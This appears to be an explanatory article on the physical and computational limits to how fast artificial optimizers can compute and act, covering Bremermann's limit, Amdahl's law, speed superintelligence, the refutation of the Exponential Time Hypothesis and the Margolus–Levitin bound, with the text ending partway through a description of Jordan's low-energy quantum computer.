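# Physical limits on how fast artificial optimizers can compute and act

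## What does it mean for an optimizer to be fast?

The laws of physics limit how fast any machine can process information. Bremermann's limit, an estimate from the 1960s, caps the number of bits a kilogram of matter can process per second. The Margolus–Levitin bound, a theorem from 1998, sets the minimum time for one step of computation with a given amount of energy. Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat a machine must release for each bit it erases. No signal between two parts of a machine can travel faster than light.

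These limits interest people who study advanced AI because a machine that thinks much faster than a human might also change the world much faster. Whether it could depends partly on how fast it computes and partly on how long outside processes take, such as growing a bacterial culture or building a factory. A definition of "fast" therefore needs to cover both.

An optimizer is any system, with or without a mind, that steers its surroundings towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. A thermostat is a weak optimizer, while chess programs, natural selection and engineering firms are stronger ones.

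### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on how well an optimizer steers. Count all the outcomes that could have happened (N), then count those that rank at least as high as the outcome the optimizer reached (n). Its optimization power, in bits, is

log₂(N / n).

Each bit halves the set of possibilities. Twenty bits correspond to hitting a target of one in a million.

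A librarian who puts ten books in alphabetical order has found the one correct order out of 3,628,800, which amounts to about 21.8 bits of optimization. If two neighbouring books end up swapped, and orders are ranked by how many pairs are out of order, then ten orders are at least as good as the librarian's (the correct one and the nine with a single neighbouring pair swapped), and the score drops to 18.5 bits.

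The calculation does not include time. Someone who shuffled the books at random every ten seconds until they happened to be sorted would need about 420 days on average, and would score the same 21.8 bits as a librarian who finished in a minute. One reader of Yudkowsky's essays complained that the measure omits the number of trials and how many of them had to run one after another. Another, commenting on the slightly earlier *Optimization* (2008), remarked that if time and resources are ignored, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky suggested there dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence, but this ratio combines time with energy and materials. It seems cleaner to keep the measure in bits as it is and ask separately how long an optimizer takes to reach an outcome of a given quality.

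### Throughput, latency and serial steps

A computer's speed can mean its throughput, the number of operations the whole machine completes per second, or its latency, the delay between a request and its result. A bakery may turn out 600 loaves an hour even though each loaf takes four hours to make. Its throughput is 600 loaves an hour, and its latency is four hours. Adding a second oven raises the throughput but doesn't change the latency.

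Some work splits into parts that can run in parallel. Ten people, for example, can peel a sack of potatoes in about a tenth of the time one person needs. Other work consists of serial steps, each of which can start only after the previous one has finished. Bread dough has to rise before it is baked, and hiring more bakers does not shorten the wait.

Anders Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a survey of the limits and consequences of faster computing, uses addition to show how parallel and serial steps combine. One processor needs 1,023 additions in a row to sum 1,024 numbers. With 512 processors, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the partial sums, and so on until the total appears after ten rounds. Those ten rounds are the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last, and extra processors cannot shorten it. Some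 problems are nearly all critical path, such as following three bodies moving under one another's gravity, where a computer works out each position from the position a moment earlier.

The distinction matters when adding up the labour of many AI systems. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five AI researchers to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee of an AI company, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. That makes 900 times as much mental labour. 900 copies at human speed would supply the same total, but they would finish an indivisible chain of reasoning no sooner than one person. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an everyday example: a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching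 at once find it only slightly sooner than one person.

### The loop

An optimizer that acts on the world repeats a loop, and different limits govern its different stages. For example, a baker improving a recipe tastes a loaf (sensing), decides to use less yeast (computing), and tells the apprentice (communicating), who mixes a new dough (acting). They must then wait for the dough to rise and bake before they can taste again.

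| Stage | What sets the least time |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, sound and other signals arrive at a finite rate, so a very short measurement catches too little to tell signal from noise |
| Computing | The Margolus–Levitin bound on the time per step; Landauer's principle, through the heat that a machine has to shed |
| Communicating | The speed of light |
| Acting | Inertia, the strength of materials and the power available |
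| Waiting | The pace of the process itself, such as a reaction, a growing culture or another person's decision; no single law covers it |

A camera that takes a million frames a second gets a thousandth as much light per frame as one that takes a thousand. Sandberg points out that the response times of moving parts tend to grow in proportion to their length, so fast computation suits small machines better than large ones. Sandberg judged that communication was already essentially at its physical limit, while computation was still very far from its limit.

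In some tasks the waiting stage almost disappears. A coding agent's environment, for example, stands still while the agent reasons (*Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, 2026). In other tasks the world keeps changing, and a good decision can arrive too late. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 tasks in six kinds of video game, including Snake and Tetris. It compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a decision model that took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six kinds of game when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, it scored 1.51 on a 100-point scale of progress, and Jev scored 13.51. Shorter delays can also cause failures. In one recorded game of Snake, a left turn was safe when a model looked, but the response took 824 milliseconds and the game advanced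 every 667, so the turn was fatal by the time it took effect.

Quick answers were not enough either, since no model the researchers tested averaged above 16.62. Doing the slow thinking between games helped. GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions for it, and Jev's average rose to 24.19.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose that one part of a task gets faster and the rest does not. If that part took up a fraction p of the original time, and it now runs s times faster, the whole task speeds up by

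speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a loop takes two days, one spent thinking and one spent waiting for a result, then the fraction spent thinking is p = 0.5. Thinking ten times faster speeds up the loop by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. With infinitely fast thought, p/s falls to zero and the speed-up is 2, because the day of waiting remains. Waiting is then the binding limit, meaning that it sets the pace and relaxing the other limits changes little. In general, the maximum speed-up from faster thought alone is 1/(1 − p), so a hundredfold gain is possible only if thinking originally took up at least 99% of the loop.

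The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer, although the 1967 paper that led to it makes the argument in words. *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* argued against people who hoped to build faster computers by connecting many processors. About 40% of executed instructions were data housekeeping, which appeared to be inherently sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two thirds, so Amdahl estimated that housekeeping alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate.

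People now apply the same reasoning well beyond computers. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists delays in scientific work: months of legal back-and-forth between universities, months of waiting for access to protected genomic data, and peer review revisions that can take years. Blekhman argues that these delays set the pace of research and that AI currently shortens almost none of them. The researchers Forethought interviewed expected something similar inside AI companies, where the computing power needed for experiments would probably limit progress even if the amount of thinking increased 900-fold.

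Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task, and an optimizer can get around that assumption in two ways. First, it can do more work in the same time instead of finishing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats AI agents as the processors in Amdahl's formula, cites computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 reply that extra processors can take on more problems. This raises throughput but doesn't help someone who needs one particular answer by Friday. Second, the optimizer can use fewer rounds of trial and error. A baker who understood yeast perfectly might need one trial loaf where another needs twenty. Amdahl's formula leaves out this possibility because it describes the same work done at a different speed.

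### Speed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain, on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the best-known passage. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the 10,000-fold mind could watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours, and have time to order a replacement, read some papers and take a nap. (Bostrom is a little generous here. A cup that falls from chest height lands in about half a second, which such a mind would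 experience as roughly an hour and a half.)

The cup still takes half a second to fall. The thesis takes an afternoon only if it needs only reading and thought; one that rests on a summer of fieldwork still takes a summer. Bostrom recognized that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope by being tiny or by living in a virtual world. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already gone further in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), arguing that if an agent and its environment speed up together, nothing changes except by an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it gets less information for each thought. It can reflect longer on every observation, which should improve its decisions, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a little evidence.

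Part of the case for fast minds rests on the speed of their components. In AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from the same book, Bostrom estimates that a neuron peaks at about 200 signals a second (200 Hz), while a modern processor runs at about two billion clock ticks a second (2 GHz), or ten million times the rate. A brain compensates by running a vast number of operations in parallel, but anything it does in under a second cannot use much more than a hundred sequential steps.

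A computer does not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because each step of its thinking takes many clock ticks. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) estimated the delays for a language model on Nvidia's A100 chip, which ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching data from the nearest cache, a small store of memory on the chip, takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, has to run for around 100 microseconds to use the chip efficiently. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 of these multiplications, one after another, to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so a token takes about 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks. The chip can work on many users' requests at once, but each request gets at most 50 tokens a second.

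Those figures are for 2024 hardware. By an estimate in the discussion under Erdil's essay, 50 tokens a second is about 20 words a second, while a quick typist manages one. Erdil therefore goes too far in concluding from those figures that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. Still, a factor of 20 is far smaller than a factor of ten million. Brains, too, are much slower as a whole than their parts. *Scientific American* reports research, published in *Neuron* in January 2025, that puts human remembering, deciding and imagining at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion.

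*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more careful version of the argument from components that allows for the extra steps. It assumes that a transistor switches billions of times a second, that a neuron fires at most a hundred times a second, and that doing the work of one neural signal takes a thousand switching operations in series. Thought could then still run 10,000 times faster than in a human. The estimate is for circuits designed for the purpose, and it depends heavily on the figure of a thousand, which is a guess, though the supplement defends it as generous. The time signals take to cross such a machine could also matter. A reply to a similar proposal, posted under Erdil's essay, calculated that a single flat chip with 10¹⁵ multiplying units would be more than a kilometre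 wide, and that the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300 kHz.

### Limits of physics and limits of engineering

Erdil's 20 milliseconds is an engineering limit. It depends on how Nvidia built a chip and how programmers arranged a network on it, and engineers could halve it without discovering any new physics. A physical limit, such as the speed of light, holds for every design. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of that speed because glass slows them down. Radio signals travel at nearly the full speed, but no design can exceed it.

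The two are harder to tell apart outside the computer. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. As Trammell says, this delay need not be a law of nature, though it looks like one. With an accurate simulator of the production line, or with better robots, the same redesign might take far less time. Blekhman's months of legal back-and-forth are even less of a physical limit, since a change of rules could eliminate them. Mathematics also sets limits. For example, a program that sorts a list of N items by comparing them needs on the order of N log N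 comparisons on any conventional machine.

Even a true physical limit holds only under its stated conditions. Landauer's limit is the minimum heat a machine must release when it erases information. This minimum is proportional to the temperature, and it would not apply to a reversible computer, which erases nothing.

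## How much can a kilogram of matter compute in a second?

A kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, according to an estimate by the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann. His 1962 paper, *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, gave the figure as 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. It applied to any data processing system, artificial or living, with the power supply included in the mass. Bremermann counted a bit as processed each time it went through a channel inside the system, such as the connection between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit.

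### From mass to bits

A computer must store information in physical states, such as a hole in a punched card or a magnetized spot on a tape, which Bremermann called markers. Suppose the marker is an amount of energy between zero and a maximum E, and instruments can tell two energies apart only if they differ by at least ΔE. The marker then has about n = E/ΔE distinguishable levels above zero.

A single marker that uses the whole range holds log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 10 bits if n is 1,000. Two markers that split the energy equally hold about 18 bits in total. The best arrangement is a thousand markers, each either empty or holding one ΔE, which together hold 1,000 bits. So a computer with energy E can represent at most E/ΔE bits at a time.

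Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the most energy that a mass m could supply. For ΔE, Bremermann turned to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he took to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time Δt of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). In a time Δt, then, the machine can read at most mc²Δt/h bits, which makes its maximum rate

mc²/h bits per second.

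For one kilogram, mc² is 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, and dividing by h gives 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ per second. Bremermann's own figure is slightly higher only because he rounded up twice. The formula does not depend on the number of processors or their arrangement. Some people complained early on that the bound was too imprecise, and Bremermann replied that it was important because it was universal.

### How sound is the argument?

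Bremermann called the result a conjecture and acknowledged that his argument did not address every complication. Physicists have since rejected some of its steps, most seriously his reading of the uncertainty principle as meaning that a more precise energy measurement must take longer. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls this a fallacy and credits Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm with refuting it. The principle does limit how fast a quantum system can change. A system with an energy spread of ΔE needs at least a time h/(4ΔE) to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its initial state.

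Bremermann also tried to reconcile his result with Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, which gives a capacity of ν log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second for a bandwidth ν and a signal-to-noise ratio S/N. If the bandwidth is mc²/h, the formula gives Bremermann's rate only when the signal and the noise are equally strong. A signal a thousand times stronger than the noise would give about ten times that rate. To address this, Bremermann interpreted the noise as quantum fluctuation. Deffner (2019), in *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production*, calls this identification "rather cavalier" and unsound. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) calls the argument almost heuristic and reports that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein objected to the same step very early.

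Bekenstein derived a replacement for Bremermann's limit from the physics of black holes. For a kilogram, it is about 3.9 × 10⁵¹ bits per second, 28 times Bremermann's figure. Deffner found Bekenstein's bound unsatisfactory too, partly because it isn't clear how it applies to quantum communication, and derived a bound of similar form without reference to black holes.

Using mc² is less of a problem, since it only makes the bound looser. A machine could use that much energy for computing only if it converted its entire mass into a usable form. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all of the energy remains as the mass of its particles. Bremermann gave two more reasons to think the estimate is too high. Some of the mass has to serve as measuring apparatus, and the machine has to use part of its capacity for redundancy because some readings will be wrong.

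Bremermann's figure of mc²/h has held up better than the argument for it. The Margolus–Levitin bound, a theorem about how energy limits speed, allows a kilogram 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times mc²/h. Bremermann's limit is therefore a decent estimate of the ceiling, though not a strict ceiling itself, and for most purposes a factor of four makes no difference at this scale.

### Bledsoe's minimum access time

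In November 1960 Bremermann told W. W. Bledsoe, another computing researcher, about the conjecture. Bledsoe immediately saw that it implied a lower limit on memory access time, the time a computer needs to read a piece of information and carry it to where it is used. Signals cross a small machine quickly, but it has little mass and so can read few bits in a given time.

Let b be Bremermann's limit per gram and d the density of the machine. A machine of volume V can read at most VdbΔt bits in a time Δt. Its signals travel an average distance of about (V/4)^(1/3), and Bledsoe assumed that in the best design this journey takes as long as the reading, which makes V about 4c³Δt³. The smallest conceivable machine holds two bits, so

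4dbc³Δt⁴ ≥ 2.

At a density of 20 grams per cubic centimetre, slightly more than that of gold, Δt is about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. This would limit a machine to roughly 10²⁰ serial steps per second. It would not limit throughput in the same way, since a larger machine can process more data in parallel.

However, the assumption about density is shaky, because the density of gold is an average over many atoms and means very little at the size considered here. Light travels about three trillionths of a metre in 10⁻²⁰ seconds, a small fraction of the width of an atom, and the two-bit machine would weigh about as much as one electron.

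### What an Earth-sized computer could search

Bremermann's paper was mainly about optimization, including how evolution finds good combinations of genes, and only its first part covered physics. He considered problems in which every combination of n yes-or-no variables has a score and the task is to find the combination with the highest score. Blind search, which uses no knowledge of how the scores are arranged, has to try all 2ⁿ combinations to be sure of finding the best one.

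Bremermann imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth (6 × 10²⁷ grams), running at his limit for the age of the Earth, which he took to be ten billion years. He calculated that its total output would be no more than about 10⁹³ bits, and later coined the word "transcomputational" for problems that need more than this. Even going from the Earth to the whole known universe adds less than 30 to the exponent, according to *Transcomputational Problems* (2015), a post on a blog about complexity theory.

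Thirty variables have about a billion combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If each trial took just one bit of processing, the budget of 10⁹³ bits would cover a search through 300 variables almost 500 times over, and a search would need at least 309 variables to exceed it. Bremermann mistakenly wrote that 300 would be enough. In practice he was nearly right, because a trial takes far more than one bit. Just sending the 300 values of each combination through a channel uses about 6 × 10⁹² bits, over half the budget, before the machine has calculated any scores.

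Each additional variable doubles the work. Compared with one Earth-sized computer, a thousand of them could handle only ten more variables, and a computer made from the known universe could handle fewer than a hundred more.

The same figure gives a limit on optimization power, which Yudkowsky measures by counting how many times an optimizer has halved the set of possible outcomes. The best of K random candidates should rank around the top 1/K of all the possibilities, which amounts to log₂ K bits. If each trial takes one bit of processing, 10⁹³ trials give about 309 bits.

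For comparison, putting 66 books in alphabetical order takes 308 bits of optimization, and 67 books take 314. An Earth-sized computer that shuffled books at random for ten billion years would therefore probably sort 66 of them, but not 67.

### Search that uses structure

A librarian can sort 67 books in well under an hour. One way is to build up a sorted row, comparing each new book with the middle of the row, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until its place is clear. This takes at most 342 comparisons in total. Each comparison eliminates about half of the places where the book could go, and with them a vast number of possible orders, while a failed shuffle eliminates only one order. The librarian beats the Earth-sized computer because alphabetical order has a structure that makes comparing two books informative. Limiting the number of operations therefore does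 not by itself determine what they can achieve.

Other problems have less helpful structure. One of the simplest methods, often called hill climbing, changes one variable at a time and keeps any change that improves the score. Bremermann showed how it gets stuck. Suppose there are two variables, and the score is 1/2 when both are 0, 1 when both are 1, and 0 when they differ. If both start at 0, changing either one lowers the score, so the search stops at 1/2 and never reaches 1. With n variables, escaping such a "point of stagnation" may require changing many of them at once, and the number of ways to do that grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

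Bremermann suspected that sexual reproduction helps evolution get past these points, and he and a programmer, S. Salaff, tried something similar on a computer. They ran several searches until each one got stuck, combined the results, and started again. On linear programming problems, which ask for the lowest cost that satisfies a set of linear constraints, this came close to the solution within seconds for four variables or fewer. With eight variables, the whole population of candidates drifted to one side and stagnated. George Dantzig's simplex method could already solve such problems, because it uses the fact that if there is a lowest cost, it can be found at a corner of the permitted region.

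Bremermann concluded that "sheer data processing quantity" would not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities. Programmers would need heuristics, by which he meant any method that helps rule out unpromising possibilities.

Chess, for example, has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, according to an estimate by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that Bremermann cited. That is 10²⁷ times the Earth-sized computer's budget. Yet in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second. Once it found a reply that refuted a move, it could skip the other replies. In most lines it also looked only a limited number of moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were. These methods don't produce perfect play, but a program can beat every human player without it.

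The figure of 10¹²⁰ also overstates the difficulty, because many different sequences lead to the same position and there are only around 10⁴⁵ legal positions. A computer that stored the result for each position would not have to analyse it again, so at Bremermann's limit an Earth-sized machine would have more than enough capacity to solve the game completely.

*Transcomputational Problems* gives other ways around the limit. Testing whether a 200-digit number is prime by dividing it by every smaller candidate could take up to 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, but better algorithms do it in under a second. Often a nearly optimal answer is good enough, and is much easier to find. One of the blog's two writers heard Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, describe his first program, which was meant to move a knight around a chessboard so that it visited every square once. Before running it he worked out that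 trying every route would take about 10²⁵ years. (An old rule of thumb, always moving to the square with the fewest onward moves, usually finds a route straight away.)

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For some problems, nobody knows a clever method that works in every case. The standard example is 3-SAT. Each instance has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", that each require at least one of three things to hold. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets all the conditions. As in Bremermann's problem, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments.

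In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest instances with n variables. If ETH is true, better algorithms could raise the Earth-sized computer's limit from about 309 variables to at most about 309/c.

AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model found on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation later that month. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as, apart from a much smaller factor,

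2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The O hides a constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes a shrinking fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Both companies produced versions that a computer can check. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof in November that is only 18 pages long.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent would not fall to half of n until n reached 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm performs an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the individual conditions). No computer could store a larger input. The refutation therefore removed a supposed mathematical limit without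 making any real 3-SAT problem easier to solve.

Practical solvers already worked well without it. The leading technique, conflict-driven clause learning, sets variables one by one until it hits a contradiction, identifies the choices that caused it, and adds a condition that rules out the same combination elsewhere in the search. These solvers often handle industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, although they can still take exponential time on hard ones. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat them.

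The new algorithm doesn't help with every hard search problem either. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best guaranteed running time is still roughly 2ⁿ steps, which would limit the Earth-sized computer to about 309 cities. Yet in 2006 a team found the shortest tour of 85,900 points from a computer chip layout and proved that it was the shortest. This was possible because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible arrangement of cities, and the chip layout was easier than that.

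Refuting ETH did not settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. "Efficiently" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT is far slower than that. The question was still open in early December 2026, when Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine. One reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI might soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months.

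In November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, resolved a related problem by proving that VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the problem as an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The result shows that no method built only from additions and multiplications can efficiently compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, for grids of every size.

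An answer to P versus NP might not change what optimizers can do in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. If P does not equal NP, solvers might still work well on the problems people care about.

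## Does energy limit how fast a computer can run?

A physical system's energy limits how quickly it can change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the previous one. If every step of a computation requires such a change, a computer's energy sets its maximum speed. Most estimates of the ultimate speed of computers assume that every step does. This is true of ordinary computers, but in 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described a machine that can compute without making such a change at every step.

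### Distinguishable states

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two called a superposition. Measuring an equal superposition gives 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A result of 0 could therefore come from either state 0 or an equal superposition. Two states are orthogonal if some measurement can always tell them apart. States 0 and 1 are orthogonal, but state 0 and an equal superposition are not.

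In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) treat the change from one state to an orthogonal one as the elementary step of computation, because a measurement can distinguish two states with certainty only if they are orthogonal. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is the simplest example.

A quantum system usually has no single energy. Measuring its energy can give any of several levels, each with its own probability, so the system has an average energy E (counted from its lowest level) and a standard deviation ΔE. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm derived the limit that Bremermann's argument needed, a minimum time of h/(4ΔE) to reach an orthogonal state. According to the review *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026), speed limits of this kind serve a different purpose from ordinary uncertainty relations because they concern how fast a system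 changes rather than which quantities can be jointly measured.

The Mandelstam–Tamm bound is weak when a system has a small chance of having a very large energy. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of having a million units of energy, and otherwise has none. Its average energy is one unit, but its spread is about 1,000 units, so the bound permits a flip 1,000 times faster than for a system with a spread of one unit. If the possible energy is larger and its probability proportionally smaller, the average stays at one unit but the permitted time shrinks towards zero.

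Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed this gap. They proved that the time is also at least

h / (4E),

however large the spread.

### The proof

Each energy level behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the hand for a level with energy Eₙ has turned through an angle xₙ = 2πEₙt/h, where a full turn is 2π. The length of the hand is pₙ, the probability of finding the system at that level, so the lengths add up to 1. All the hands start out pointing the same way. The system reaches an orthogonal state when they cancel out, which means that

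Σ pₙ cos xₙ = 0 and Σ pₙ sin xₙ = 0.

Margolus and Levitin used an inequality that holds for every x from zero upwards:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Now average both sides over all the levels, weighting each by its probability. The cosine and sine terms disappear, leaving

0 ≥ 1 − (2/π) × (average angle).

The average angle must therefore be at least π/2, a quarter turn. Since the average angle is 2πEt/h, it follows that t ≥ h/(4E).

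Two hands of equal length can cancel after an average of a quarter turn. One belongs to the lowest energy level and never moves, while the other has energy 2E and makes half a turn. In the one-in-a-million example, the hands never cancel because the moving hand is far too short.

A system has to obey both bounds, so its minimum time is whichever is longer. Levitin and Toffoli proved that this combined bound is tight, so nobody can derive a stricter limit on a single flip from the average energy and the spread alone. A system can reach the bound exactly only when ΔE equals E, as with the two equal hands, but for any other values some states come arbitrarily close. Sönnerborn (2026), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, worked out which systems reach the Margolus–Levitin bound when their state is a statistical mixture. They too can occupy only the lowest energy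 level and one other.

### One flip or a long sequence

The two-handed system swings back and forth between two states, like a light that someone keeps switching on and off. Visiting new states takes longer. For a system that goes through a repeating cycle of N mutually orthogonal states, Margolus and Levitin found that each step takes at least

((N − 1)/N) × h/(2E).

A system that cycles between two distinguishable states needs at least h/(4E) per step, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its ground state. With three states the minimum is h/(3E), and as the cycle gets longer it approaches h/(2E), twice the two-state minimum. A long computation can therefore pass through at most 2E/h distinguishable states per second, or about 3 × 10³³ for each joule of energy.

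Changes that depend only on the observer's motion are excluded because they can't be used to compute. For example, an atom with a fixed energy appears in one distinct position after another when seen from a passing train.

### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied the Margolus–Levitin bound to an "ultimate laptop", an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast as physics permits. With E equal to mc², the rate of 4E/h comes to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An earlier draft, *Physical limits to computation* (1999), gave half that figure because it used the rate for long sequences of states, whereas the later version counts flips of individual bits.

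How much information the laptop can store depends on how many states its matter can be in. Lloyd estimated this by treating the laptop as a litre of radiation with an energy of mc². It would hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, each flipping roughly 10¹⁹ times a second, at a temperature of 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin. That is nearly 40 times as hot as the centre of the Sun, and Lloyd compared the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

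Correcting errors means getting rid of unwanted information, which gives off heat, and the laptop can shed heat only through its surface. Lloyd calculated that it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's power output.

Parallel processing does not change the total number of operations per second. If the laptop divides its energy equally among N logic gates (the parts that carry out single operations), each gate gets E/N and can flip 4E/(Nh) times a second, so together they still perform 4E/h operations a second. But a computation made up of serial steps has the lowest latency when most of the energy goes to the few gates working on the current step, while a search that splits into independent parts can use a billion slow gates just as well as one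 fast one.

Ordinary computers are so much slower partly because nearly all of their energy stays in the mass of their particles. Lloyd pointed out that they also use billions of electrons to register a single bit, which makes them reliable and easier to manufacture but spreads the energy over many particles that all register the same bit. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. That much energy in a single qubit would be enough to flip it in about two billionths of a nanosecond.

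A safer design would keep its atoms intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and ordinary electromagnetic forces flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This seems a more useful ceiling than 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for anything people might build, although Lloyd warned that getting data in and out of such a machine would be a serious problem.

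### Quantum processors near the bound

Some machines already flip bits about as fast as their energy allows. Ishida and Hasegawa (2025), in *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit*, tested a superconducting IBM processor that they could reach only through the cloud. They ran jobs that flipped a qubit up to 500,000 times in a row, and worked out from the extra running time that one flip took 32 nanoseconds. By the speed limits, the interaction that drives the flip must then have an energy of at least 5.2 × 10⁻²⁷ joules. Published drive strengths for similar qubits correspond to between 3.3 × 10⁻²⁷ and 3.3 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, so the processor appears to work within about a factor of ten of the limit. (Ishida and Hasegawa did not measure this processor's drive energy directly.)

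That energy is a tiny part of what the whole machine uses. Control signals must start about a million times stronger than the qubit needs, because the wiring weakens them on the way into the refrigerator.

The Margolus–Levitin proof assumes that the forces on the system stay constant, but most quantum processors control their qubits with pulses that vary over time. Sönnerborn notes that the theorem has no general extension to such cases. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound does extend to them, with the energy spread averaged over the operation, so these processors still have a speed limit.

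### Jordan's counterexample

The step from "a flip takes at least h/(4E)" to "a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations per second" assumes that each operation takes the machine to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this is not necessary. The construction adapts a design by the physicist Richard Feynman, and works as follows for a computation with G gates:

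1. Add a clock to the qubits that hold the data. The clock is a row of further qubits, exactly one of which holds a 1. The position of the 1 records how many gates the machine has applied.
2. Choose the forces between the qubits so that the 1 can hop along the row. When it hops forward, the next gate acts on the data, and when it hops back, that gate's effect is undone. The 1 then moves like a free particle along a line.
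3. Add G gates that do nothing at the beginning of the computation, and another G at the end.
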